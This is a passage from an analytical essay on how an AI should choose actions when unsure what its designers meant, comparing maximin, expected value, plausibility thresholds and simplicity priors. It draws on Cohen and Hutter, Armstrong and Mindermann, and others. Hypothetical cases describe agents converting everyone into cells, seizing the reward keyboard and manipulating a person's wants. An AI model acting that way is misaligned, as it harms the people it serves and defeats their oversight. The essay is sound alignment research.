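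The third act shows a further difference if the agent may choose lotteries. Suppose it treats the sick with probability 1 − t and converts everything with probability t. Its expected score is 8(1 − t) on R2 and (1 − t) + 1,000,000t on B. These scores are equal, at almost 8, when t is about 0.000007, and that lottery has the highest worst expected score available. The agent can therefore treat the sick, but with about a seven-in-a-million chance of wiping everybody out instead.

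Enormous stakes on B therefore reduce its influence on a maximin agent and increase its influence on an expected-value agent. Small stakes do the opposite. If we divide all of B's scores by a million, an expected-value agent with a credence of 0.001 in B treats the sick. A maximin agent that can't randomise still grows the cultures. A maximin agent that can randomise needs a much larger chance of conversion to raise its score on B, so it converts everything with a probability of 8/9.

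For any fixed set of finite scores, an expected-value agent stops obeying B once its credence in B is low enough, whereas maximin obeys B however low that credence is. But when the expected-value agent obeys B, it picks the act that B ranks first. Maximin without lotteries picks the cultures, which B ranks far below converting everything. B can stop maximin from choosing treatment, but maximin will choose B's favourite act only if that act also does tolerably well on R1 and R2.

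These results also depend on the zeros in the table. Most people would call converting everybody into cells a catastrophe, so suppose it scores −1,000,000 on R1 and R2. An expected-value agent would then need a credence in B of just over a half to convert everything. The best maximin lottery would give conversion a chance of about 3.5 in a million, and its worst expected score would be 4.5. But large negative scores protect people only from acts that are terrible on the sensible readings. An act that left the sick untreated while filling empty planets with cells would still score about 0 on R1 and R2, so an expected-value agent could still choose it because of its score on B.

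### Whether bounded scores or normalisation would help

A common remedy for fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count. Baker tests this by replacing each score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which barely changes small scores but keeps every score between −100 and 100. In his example, the moderate theory then wins by about 9.97 to 5.

The function also works for the expected-value agent here. Converting everything now scores 100 on B, which adds only 0.1 to the expected value at a credence of 0.001. But the function never changes the order of two scores, so it can't change which act has the highest worst score, and a maximin agent without lotteries still grows the cultures. With lotteries the function makes things worse, because conversion is worth only 100 on B and the agent therefore needs a 6.5% chance of it to bring its expected score on B level with R2.

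Baker has two objections to the ceiling even for expected value. First, the ceiling hides real differences between large stakes. Suppose one theory puts 100,000 at stake and another 10,000, with credences of 0.49 and 0.51. The function turns both numbers into 100, so the agent follows the second theory, although the first has ten times as much at stake and almost the same credence. Second, someone unsure about morality should presumably also be unsure whether this much risk aversion is right. If they average over the bounded and unbounded rules, the unbounded one brings back the enormous numbers.

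Another remedy is normalisation, which rescales theories so that each has equal influence. For theories that can't otherwise be compared, MacAskill and his co-authors give every theory's scores the same variance across the available options. In the three-act table, an expected-value agent using this method converts everything only if its credence in B is above about 53%.

Baker objects that normalisation makes the rule ignore stakes. His example is someone torn equally between Peter Singer's demanding views on helping the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion, based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, Singer's view should have more influence because much more is at stake if it's true, but normalisation gives the two equal influence. The same problem arises for the agent told to protect people. If its only options are treatment and modest cultures,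 and it divides the credence it doesn't give B equally between R1 and R2, then without normalisation it needs a credence in B above 6/7 to grow cultures. With normalisation, anything above a half is enough, because B's one-point difference now counts as much as R1's seven-point difference.

Maximin also needs a zero point, which equal variance doesn't supply. If the designers leave each reading's average score unchanged, B's scores are all far above the others and maximin chooses treatment. If they set every average to zero, maximin favors the cultures by about 0.000002.

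| Remedy | Expected value, credence in B 0.001 | Maximin without lotteries | Maximin with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | convert everything | grow cultures | treat, with a 0.0007% chance of converting everything |
| Scores bounded at 100 | treat | grow cultures | treat, with a 6.5% chance of converting everything |
| Equal variance, averages at zero | treat | grow cultures | treat, with a 44% chance of converting everything |

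Both remedies shrink B's largest score. An expected-value agent needs this, but for a maximin agent that can randomise, the large score made B easier to satisfy, because the agent had to give B's highest-scoring action only a small probability.

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

The best-known attack on maximin came decades before anyone applied it to AI goals. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines that you live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you should take the New York job, however safe flying is and however much you want the other one. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, because a car might hit you.

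Harsanyi thinks the underlying mistake is to let behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely possibility, regardless of how unlikely it is. B is a good example of this mistake. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that this happens only when maximising expected value would lead to nearly the same choices.

He also argues that nobody can avoid probabilities by using maximin. If I let you choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if she loses, your choice shows which outcome you think is at least as likely as the other. Similarly, he says, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. This is right about the original two-act table, where all the weight falls on B, but it is too strong as a general claim. With the third act and lotteries available, the weights that would justify the maximin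 choice give B only about eight in a million.

Harsanyi's main target was Rawls, who held that a just society should be arranged to benefit its worst-off members, a principle known as maximin. Harsanyi objected that if two patients had pneumonia and a doctor had enough antibiotic for only one, maximin would require the doctor to treat a patient dying of cancer, who would gain a few months, over one who was otherwise healthy. Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of a society and not for doctors' decisions. Harsanyi found this inept, because a government dividing its health budget between hopeless and curable patients faces the same choice on a large scale.

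In a more relevant answer from the same article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and offered reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, and that neither had simply made an error in decision theory.

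This defence may work for Rawls's theory of justice, but it doesn't apply to an agent choosing among readings. The worst-off person in a society is a real person with a claim on the others, whereas B is probably just a mistake about what the designers meant, and nobody is wronged when the agent scores badly on it. The example also fails to meet the conditions under which Rawls thought the rule rational. The designers could not be content with the cautious choice, since it leaves most of the sick untreated, and treatment's low score on B is not an unacceptable outcome.

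### Whether a good reason for a minimum is a reason for a better average

An alignment researcher who defends averaging has compared it with minimising for a more detailed kind of goal. The designers list all the variables that might matter, in three groups. Some are valuable in proportion to their amount. Others are necessary, like the existence of conscious minds, so that the valuable ones count for nothing without them. The rest, like suffering, are disastrous if they go far below zero. In each group only some of the variables really matter, and the AI doesn't know which. For a guess σ about which ones do, the utility is

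U_σ = (Σ v₁) × Π H(v₂) − Σ e^(−v₃).

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ run over the valuable, necessary and dangerous variables that σ picks out. H is 1 if a variable is above zero and 0 otherwise. One agent averages U_σ over all the guesses, and the other takes the minimum.

The averaging agent is already fairly cautious. If n of the N dangerous variables matter, each one contributes −(n/N)e^(−v) to the average, so the penalty still becomes enormous when v is very negative. Getting n somewhat wrong only rescales the penalty. But leaving a variable off the list, or putting it in the wrong group, can be ruinous, because the agent may sacrifice it for something else. Neither averaging nor taking a minimum can make up for a missing variable.

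The two agents differ most over the necessary variables. Suppose there are a trillion trillion candidates and only one of them matters. If the averaging agent lets one candidate fall below zero, it loses a trillion-trillionth of the value in the first group. The minimising agent behaves as if every candidate mattered, so it won't let any of them fall below zero, however large the gain in the first group.

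If one candidate is already below zero, the minimising agent can do enormous damage. Suppose the valuable variables total 1,000,000 and nothing dangerous is happening. The minimum is 0, because some guess includes the failed variable. Suppose also that an available act would cut the total to 1 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising that variable above zero. The act raises the expected minimum from 0 to a billionth, so the agent takes it, and would do so however large the original total was. This is a form of fanaticism in which the agent stands to gain only a total of 1, whereas an expected-value agent would give up a great deal for a tiny chance only if it stood to gain even more.

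The researcher concludes that any good reason for using a minimum can be used to improve an average instead. If averaging causes a problem, the designers should ask how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then include the answer in the average. Someone who knew a theorem limiting the damage a minimising agent can do could also use it to improve the average.

The researcher admits that this is not fully proven. The argument is weakest in the situation that motivated maximin, where designers can't state their trade-offs or don't trust the ones they would write down. Asking how much you would give up to avoid a problem assumes that you know about the problem and can weigh it against other things. The researcher grants that taking the minimum might be safer in practice for people who are bad at weighing trade-offs, though the examples above make it doubtful. The claim that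 an average can do "as well or better" also depends on the standard of success. Averaging wins by definition if the standard is expected value by the agent's own credences, but no average can beat maximin if the standard is the worst score.

An averaging agent can imitate maximin in a single choice by using the least favourable weights as its credences. But those weights change with the acts on offer, so no fixed set of credences works both for the original two acts and for all three with lotteries. Even in the three-act case, treatment and converting everything have the same expected value at those weights, so the agent would have no reason to choose the near-certain treatment over converting everything outright.

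## Theorems on excluding hypotheses by plausibility

Maximin lets B control the agent because it ignores credence. A natural repair is to add a plausibility threshold, so that the agent drops any reading with too little credence and applies maximin to the rest. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that treats its world models this way learns to do at least as well as a mentor, and that it will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of disaster. But the second result requires the agent to keep a model that almost nobody would believe.

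### The pessimistic agent

At each time step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a countable set of world models and gives each model ν a credence w(ν) above zero. It updates these credences by Bayes' rule, so a model gains credence when it assigned the latest observation and reward a higher probability than the other models did on average. The theorems assume that the true environment, μ, is one of the models. A model's predictions may depend on the whole history, so the theorems cover environments in which no situation recurs.

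The value of a policy under a model is its expected discounted reward,

V = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the next reward and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1.

To choose a policy, the agent takes models in order of credence, highest first, until their total credence exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more cautious.

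Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its credences, and calculates the value X of following that mentor in that world. Y is the best worst-case value the agent can get by its own choices. The agent defers to the mentor if Y is 0 or if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a fresh random number that is positive but can be very small. True rewards must never fall below some fixed positive amount, which ensures that Y is 0 only finitely often.

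Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the true value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to 0, but they give no rate for either. The proofs rely on a "merging" lemma, which says that as observations accumulate, every model either comes to predict correctly what will happen, given how the agent actually behaves, or loses all its credence. The models in the set therefore end up agreeing, so taking the worst case among them does the agent little harm.

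### The precedent theorem and its odd model

Let E be any event that a program can recognise quickly enough from the history and the current action. The designers need not know how to define it. The theorem states that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. Either E never happens, or the mentor chooses the action that first brings it about.

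The proof uses an invented model, μ_E, which matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. It goes as follows:

1. The agent's set contains every model within certain limits on computing time and memory. Checking for E is cheap, so μ_E is in the set too. The constant c_E is its initial credence divided by that of the true model.
2. Until E happens, μ_E and μ make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their credences.
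3. The models that the agent leaves out have a total credence below 1 − β. If μ_E has more than that, the agent must have kept it.
4. Any policy that causes E now has a value of 0 under μ_E, so its worst-case value is 0. If some other policy does better, the agent picks that one. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent defers to the mentor.

The argument can fail only if misleading observations push the credence in μ, and with it the credence in μ_E, too low. By Doob's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that credence in the truth ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting k = c_E · w(μ) / (1 − β) gives the bound.

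Suppose w(μ) is 0.5 and c_E is 0.001. To guarantee a failure chance of at most 1%, the agent needs (1 − β)/0.0005 ≤ 0.01, so β must be at least 0.999995. An agent with β at or below 0.9995 gets no guarantee, and this includes a 95% pessimistic agent. The assumption about w(μ) is generous, since an agent with many models would start with far less credence in the true one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time and use the resulting credences as its starting point.

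With β at 0.999995, the agent also has to keep every other model that has more than five millionths of its credence, however strange. This probably makes it less capable. As a rule of thumb, Cohen and Hutter expect an agent to act on a pattern in its observations if a reasonable observer would be more than β sure that the pattern is real. They think people miss many patterns that are 99% certain, but at 0.999995, the chance that a pattern is a coincidence would have to be below one in 200,000 for the agent to act on it.

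μ_E is a controlling hypothesis, in the sense used for readings, because the agent might cause E if it dropped μ_E. This kind of control was the problem with B, but here it makes the agent safe. The proof doesn't assume that E is bad, so it applies equally when E is the first cure for a disease.

The theorem also covers only the step at which E happens, not the steps leading up to it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. They prove that the agent's long-run share of heads is above a half for any β. An observer who suspects a bias towards heads will therefore, with probability 1, become 99% sure of it, although the mentor alone would probably never have caused this. The precedent theorem applies to this event too, so if β is high enough, the mentor probably makes the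 choice that finally convinces the observer, after the agent's earlier choices have nearly done so. Similarly, a mentor who would never cause a disaster from a normal starting point might cause one from a position that the agent had created.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee without a cut-off, by using fanaticism as a safety device. Their agent maximises expected value over all its models, which allow rewards as low as −L, although true rewards are between 0 and 1. If it has credence q in models that predict −L for ever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or less, so it always does this if q is at least 2/(L + 1), which is about two in a million when L is a million.

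They prove that the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K(E) therefore doubles the L required. They say the 2020 bound is looser because it also depends on the environment's complexity. They acknowledge that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad and could not outperform its mentors.

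Models like μ_E can also stop an agent from learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes "dogmatic beliefs", such as the belief that merely departing from a certain policy is strong evidence of living in a low-reward universe. An agent with this belief may never explore enough to find out that the belief is wrong. A mentor can show the agent better options, but Plaut (2025) notes in *Learning When Not to Learn* that capable mentors may be too expensive to use at scale. His agent can instead abstain for a reward of 0. He proves that when everything the agent meets is very unfamiliar, it cannot safely discover where acting would be worthwhile.

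Some methods still choose by the worst case over a set of plausible models. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a set of models consistent with the data and starts from policies designed for bad cases. A proposed Bayesian guardrail against harmful acts also relies on a set of plausible hypotheses.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over to readings

Cohen and Hutter's theorems are about world models, so what follows is an inference from them. A world model predicts observations, which can count against it. A reading only scores the results. R1, R2 and B all go with the same predictions about which patients will recover and how fast a culture will grow. By Bayes' rule, after any history h,

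c(B | h) / c(R1 | h) = [c(B) / c(R1)] × [P(h | B) / P(h | R1)].

If the two readings predict the same observations, the last factor is always 1, so the ratio never changes. If B starts with a credence of 0.001, it still has 0.001 after a million observations. The initial credences therefore determine whether a given β permanently admits or excludes B. The readings also never merge, and treatment will keep scoring 10, 8 and 1.

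The model μ_E also keeps its ratio to the truth, because the agent never does the thing that would test it. But μ_E only rules out an act. A different world model could require one, for example by predicting zero reward from today unless the agent grows cell cultures. If the agent grows none and is rewarded anyway, it can discard that model. Observation thus tends to remove world models that require strange acts, but not those that rule them out. B also requires growing cell cultures, but no observation removes it, because the agent never receives B's score as a reward.

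Both performance results then fail. Suppose Cohen and Hutter's agent used readings in place of world models, with the scores from the original two-act table divided by ten. B has a credence of 0.001, R1 and R2 share the rest equally, and β is 0.9995, so B is in the set. Growing cultures has the best worst-case score, 0.2. The mentor would treat the sick, which scores 1 on R1 and 0.8 on R2. If Z is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent defers about 35% of the time and grows cultures the other 65%, no matter how much experience it gains.

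Cohen and Hutter discuss a case that is closer to uncertainty about goals. An agent's reward might be whatever number someone types at a keyboard, or it might depend on how satisfied its operators are. Both models fit the record. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would leave the keyboard alone, because seizing it has a low value if the reward depends on satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument. In their case, caution works well between two sensible hypotheses, much as it does between R1 and R2. But their agent could test the hypotheses, because it observes its reward.

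The agent told to protect people can get some evidence by asking its designers. Suppose again that their answers are right 99 times in 100. If they answer "people", the agent's credence in B falls from 0.001 to about one in 100,000. That is still enough to keep B in the set when β is 0.999995, but a second independent answer would reduce it to about one in ten million and remove B. This improves on plain maximin, under which the answer had no effect. But asking helps only with readings that predict different answers, and "people" doesn't distinguish bodies from minds.

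### How the division of hypotheses changes the result

Which hypotheses a threshold excludes also depends on how the designers divide them. Suppose that R1, R2 and B have credences of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and β is 0.95. R1 and R2 together have 0.96, so the agent leaves B out and treats the sick. Now suppose that the designers notice twenty slightly different medical tests for whether a body is alive. They replace R1 with twenty versions, each with a credence of 0.03 and the same scores for both acts as R1. B is now the second most plausible reading, so the agent takes R2, then B, and then nineteen versions of R1, for a total of 0.97. It leaves out one version of R1 but keeps B, and therefore grows cell cultures.

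A fixed cut-off has the opposite weakness. If the agent drops every reading with a credence below 0.001, it keeps B, which has a credence of 0.04. But if the designers divide B into fifty versions, one for each of fifty types of cell, each version has a credence of 0.0008 and the agent drops them all.

| Threshold | Division of the readings | B | Act chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top readings until above 0.95 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 | out | treat the sick |
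| Top readings until above 0.95 | R1 in twenty parts of 0.03 | in | grow cultures |
| Drop anything below 0.001 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 | in | grow cultures |
| Drop anything below 0.001 | B in fifty parts of 0.0008 | out | treat the sick |

The world and the designers' intentions are the same in the first two rows, and also in the last two. The threshold causes the difference in results within each pair, because duplicate hypotheses make no difference to maximin alone.

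Cohen and Hutter's theorem avoids the first problem. A hypothesis with a credence above 1 − β stays in the set however finely anyone divides the others, and their proof ensures that μ_E's credence is above that threshold. The designers could likewise avoid the problem by setting β at 0.97, but B would then stay in the set however finely anyone divided R1.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Philosophers have met the same difficulty with outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The expected payout is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play. In response, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that very small probabilities be ignored.

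Nobody has settled how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports that the Comte de Buffon chose a threshold of 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The highest threshold is more than a hundred billion times the lowest. Monton thinks each person may set their own, which doesn't much help someone designing an agent for others. Stuart Armstrong has similarly objected that β gives no guidance on when to be cautious.

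A probability threshold can even exclude every possible result. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 99, there are 101 equally likely results, each with a probability below 1 in 100. The game is worth $49 on average, but someone who ignores results with a probability below 1 in 100 would ignore all of them and have no basis for valuing the game.

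In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an example closer to the twenty versions of R1. The devil offers you ten years of happy life with a probability of 1/2. You should accept if this counts as one outcome, but be indifferent if it counts as the many slightly different ways those years could go, because the probability of each is below the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the approach "inescapably partition-sensitive".

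One reply is to set a rule for which readings count as separate. Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The equivalent rule for readings would merge any that give the same scores to every available act. This would recombine the twenty versions of R1, since they give the same scores to both acts. But if one version scored treatment at 10 and another at 9.99, they would count as separate again, and adding a new act could split readings that had previously been merged.

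Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better repair, which they call tail discounting. Except to break ties, it ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, rather than ignoring outcomes that are individually improbable. They then average what is left, but a cautious agent could take the minimum instead. With a 5% tail and the credences above, the agent would ignore B when scoring each act, because B gives each act its lowest score and has a credence of only 0.04. It would then treat the sick, as it does without B. Dividing R1 or B into parts doesn't change the result, because the rule adds up credence in order of score.

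This solves the division problem, but it has drawbacks. The rule treats sensible readings with low credence the same as absurd ones. If R2 had a credence of 0.04, the agent could keep bodies alive with no regard for their minds. Tail discounting also violates the principle of independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing not reverse your preference between them. Under a 5% threshold, for example, a 6% risk counts, but if a coin toss first decides whether you face the gamble, the risk falls to 3% and is ignored. Kosonen shows that people who violate independence in this way can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss, though she also discusses a way to avoid it.

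Simpler versions have a more basic fault. They can violate dominance by failing to prefer an option that is at least as good as another on every reading and better on one. Suppose two treatments score the same on R1 and R2, but one is far better on B. An agent that ignores B is indifferent between them. The agent could use B to break ties, but Kosonen shows that the corresponding rule for outcomes still violates dominance in some cases.

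Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must have at least one of three unwelcome features. It must be reckless, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical, be timid, which means rejecting a swap like his however large the prize, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Tail discounting is timid in an especially extreme way. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) nevertheless defends a moderate view against the recent arguments for fanaticism.

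The de minimis principle in risk management is the practice of ignoring small risks. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that it fails whether people apply it locally or globally. Suppose a chemical gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a town of a thousand people, the chance that anyone dies is about one in a thousand, which the local council might decide to ignore. If ten thousand such towns do the same, about ten people will die. A regulator could instead assess the whole population, but would then also have to account for future exposures and other chemicals, which nobody with limited time and information can do.

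This argument applies to readings only in part. If the designers meant B, they meant it in every decision, so ignoring it a thousand times leaves the chance of error at 4%, although the potential loss grows. But the chances add up when the agent ignores many readings at once. A thousand readings with a credence of 0.0009 each would all fall below a cut-off of 0.001, even though together they would have 90% of the agent's credence. Cohen and Hutter's rule prevents this because the hypotheses it excludes always have a total credence below 1 − β.

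Terje Aven and a co-author named Seif replied that the principle is a useful perspective for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answered them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this can justify treating that probability as zero. This argument seems to fit B, but if the agent's credence in B were exactly zero, no evidence could ever raise it, which was also the drawback for Doug.

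The philosopher Martin Smith would replace the probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an outcome would be. A particular ticket winning a lottery, for example, is improbable but not abnormal. Describing an abnormal event in more detail doesn't make it normal, so this threshold should depend less on how the possibilities are divided. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against the proposal in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Smith's threshold would probably exclude B, whether B is treated as one hypothesis or divided into fifty, because it would be very abnormal for people who wrote "protect people" to have meant cells in a dish. But the agent would need a standard for what is abnormal, and it couldn't get one by observing patients and cell cultures.

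## Theorems on excluding readings by simplicity

No observation of patients or cell cultures makes B less plausible relative to R1, so much depends on the agent's initial credences. Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, would set these by a formula, so nobody would have to judge which readings are absurd. But counting cells may well be simpler than counting people.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

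The description length K(r) of a reading r, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A simplicity prior gives each reading a weight of 2^(−K(r)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into credences.

This puts many absurd readings at a disadvantage. A reading that counts bodies except on Tuesdays, for example, has to describe bodies and then add the exception. B does not have this disadvantage. In a world model made of cells, B needs only a test for whether a cell is alive and human. R1 also needs a rule for which cells make up one body and for when that body is dead, since some of its cells outlive it. R2 needs an account of what a mind is and what makes it the same mind tomorrow. Nobody has measured how long these descriptions are, but B's is probably the shortest.

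Suppose the lengths are 30 bits for B, 40 for R1 and 50 for R2. Real lengths would be far greater, but only the differences affect the credences. The table also shows a second programming language, which has no built-in term for a cell, so stating B in it takes 20 more bits.

| Reading | Bits, first language | Credence | Bits, second language | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: cells | 30 | 0.99902 | 50 | 0.00097 |
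| R1: bodies | 40 | 0.00098 | 40 | 0.99805 |
| R2: minds | 50 | 0.00000095 | 50 | 0.00097 |

In the first language, an agent that keeps the most plausible readings until their combined credence exceeds 0.95 keeps only B. With a cut-off of 0.9995, it keeps B and R1 but drops R2. It grows cell cultures in both cases. An expected-value agent now grows them too, because it is more than 99.9% sure of B. Averaging protected the patients earlier only because B had a low credence then.

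### The invariance theorem and its limit

The usual defence of description length is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages L and M, there is a constant c such that

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

A program written in M will run in L if you put an interpreter for M in front of it, so the shortest programs for the same output in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this bound can be arbitrarily large, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

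A 20-bit difference is small for an interpreter, but it changes a reading's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. In the second language, the agent with a cut-off of 0.95 keeps only R1 and treats the sick. It also drops R2, which now has the same credence as B, so no cut-off based on credence could keep one and drop the other.

In science the constant matters less, because evidence eventually outweighs it. Twenty independent observations, each twice as likely under one theory as under another, cancel a 20-bit difference. Such observations can't distinguish between readings that make the same predictions, but the designers' answers could. An answer that is right 99 times in 100 provides about 6.6 bits of evidence, so three independent answers would nearly cancel the 20-bit difference. This figure assumes a known connection between what the designers say and what they want.

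### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann studied this connection for human behaviour in general. They describe a person by a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A reward R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The agent knows π completely, so it would learn nothing by watching the person for longer.

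Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the given policy. So if you know nothing about how rational a person is, you can't exclude any account of what the person wants.

The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent follows, its regret (its shortfall from the best available score) on some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy has on any reward. A reward and its negative show why. For any policy,

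Regret on R + regret on −R = best score on R − worst score on R,

so one of the two regrets must be at least half the range. In the original two-act table, treating the sick has a regret of 0 on R1 and 7 on −R1, and growing cultures has the reverse. Tossing a coin between them gives 3.5 on each, and nothing does better.

A maximin agent that can't exclude −R1 may also avoid the acts that score highest on R1. Treatment scores 10 on R1 and −10 on −R1, and the cultures score 3 and −3. If these are the only two readings in the candidate set, an act's worst score is minus the absolute value of its R1 score. So even without B, the agent prefers the cultures to treatment, and if shutting down scored 0, it would prefer that to either.

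### Degenerate pairs that are nearly as simple as possible

"No free lunch" theorems say that nothing can be learned without assumptions. Assuming a simplicity prior usually gets around them, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't in this case. They construct three degenerate planner-reward pairs, each compatible with the person's policy.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
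|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the act π takes, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the act π takes, 0 for others | Gets everything wrong |

The proof that these pairs are simple starts with the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any pair in the table. In a reasonable language, a short program of at most c bits can carry out these steps, so each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The language must be reasonable because someone could otherwise invent one that expresses the true pair as the single symbol 0.

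The same method produces a reversed pair. The planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Under the reversed pair, the person wants the opposite of everything they really want and plans against those wants. The reversed pair's length is within c bits of the true pair's, so simplicity can't clearly separate human values from their negatives.

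Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. One reason is that the true pair has to specify the size of every human bias. In a well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and sometimes with themselves, so any split contains many arbitrary choices. They add that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple method for making the split.

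Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. The first degenerate pair takes about as long to run as the policy, and so do the others if the planner is allowed to read the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

The paper concludes that an agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which it cannot get from observation. Its example is a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. In this situation, one reward is the exact negative of the other. If you could read her algorithm, you might see whether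 it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. But you would have to assume that its variables mean what their names suggest.

An appendix gives a case in which an unlikely reward controls an agent that maximises expected value. The agent can manipulate a person into wanting something easy, and has a small credence ε that whatever the person then wants is what they truly want. Serving the person's present wants would score 8. Manipulation would score 100 on the new wants and 7.5 on the present ones. The agent therefore manipulates the person if 100ε + 7.5(1 − ε) is more than 8, which is true when ε is above about 0.54%.

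### Whether the true pair might be the simplest after all

A critic on an alignment forum replied that the paper shows only that the true pair is complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might apply the true planner to the true reward. In that case, each degenerate pair would contain the true pair, because it contains the policy, and would be slightly longer. The theorems don't rule this out. The critic added that people could construct degenerate pairs of physical laws and initial conditions just as easily, yet Occam's razor seems to work in physics.

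Armstrong answered that the true pair produces more than the policy, because it also specifies how biased the person is in each situation. Unless some short program derives those biases from the policy, the pair must be longer, and nobody has found such a program. He also argued that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could complete their work, whereas somebody who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide which acts were mistakes. He said that excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only two bits of information, but that others almost as bad would replace them, and excluding those too would amount to specifying the true pair by hand.

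The critic is right that the conjecture is unproved. But even if it is false, a cautious agent has a problem, because a hypothesis can control maximin without being the most plausible. If c is 10 bits and the true pair has a credence of 0.5, the reversed pair has a credence of at least 0.0004, so a pessimistic agent with β at 0.999995 would have to keep it.

### What later identification results add

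Most later work makes stronger assumptions about the person and then measures how much ambiguity remains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences from choices. Even though these methods assume that people are rational apart from random shocks, many rewards still explain the same behaviour. One extra assumption economists use is that they already know the reward for one act in each state.

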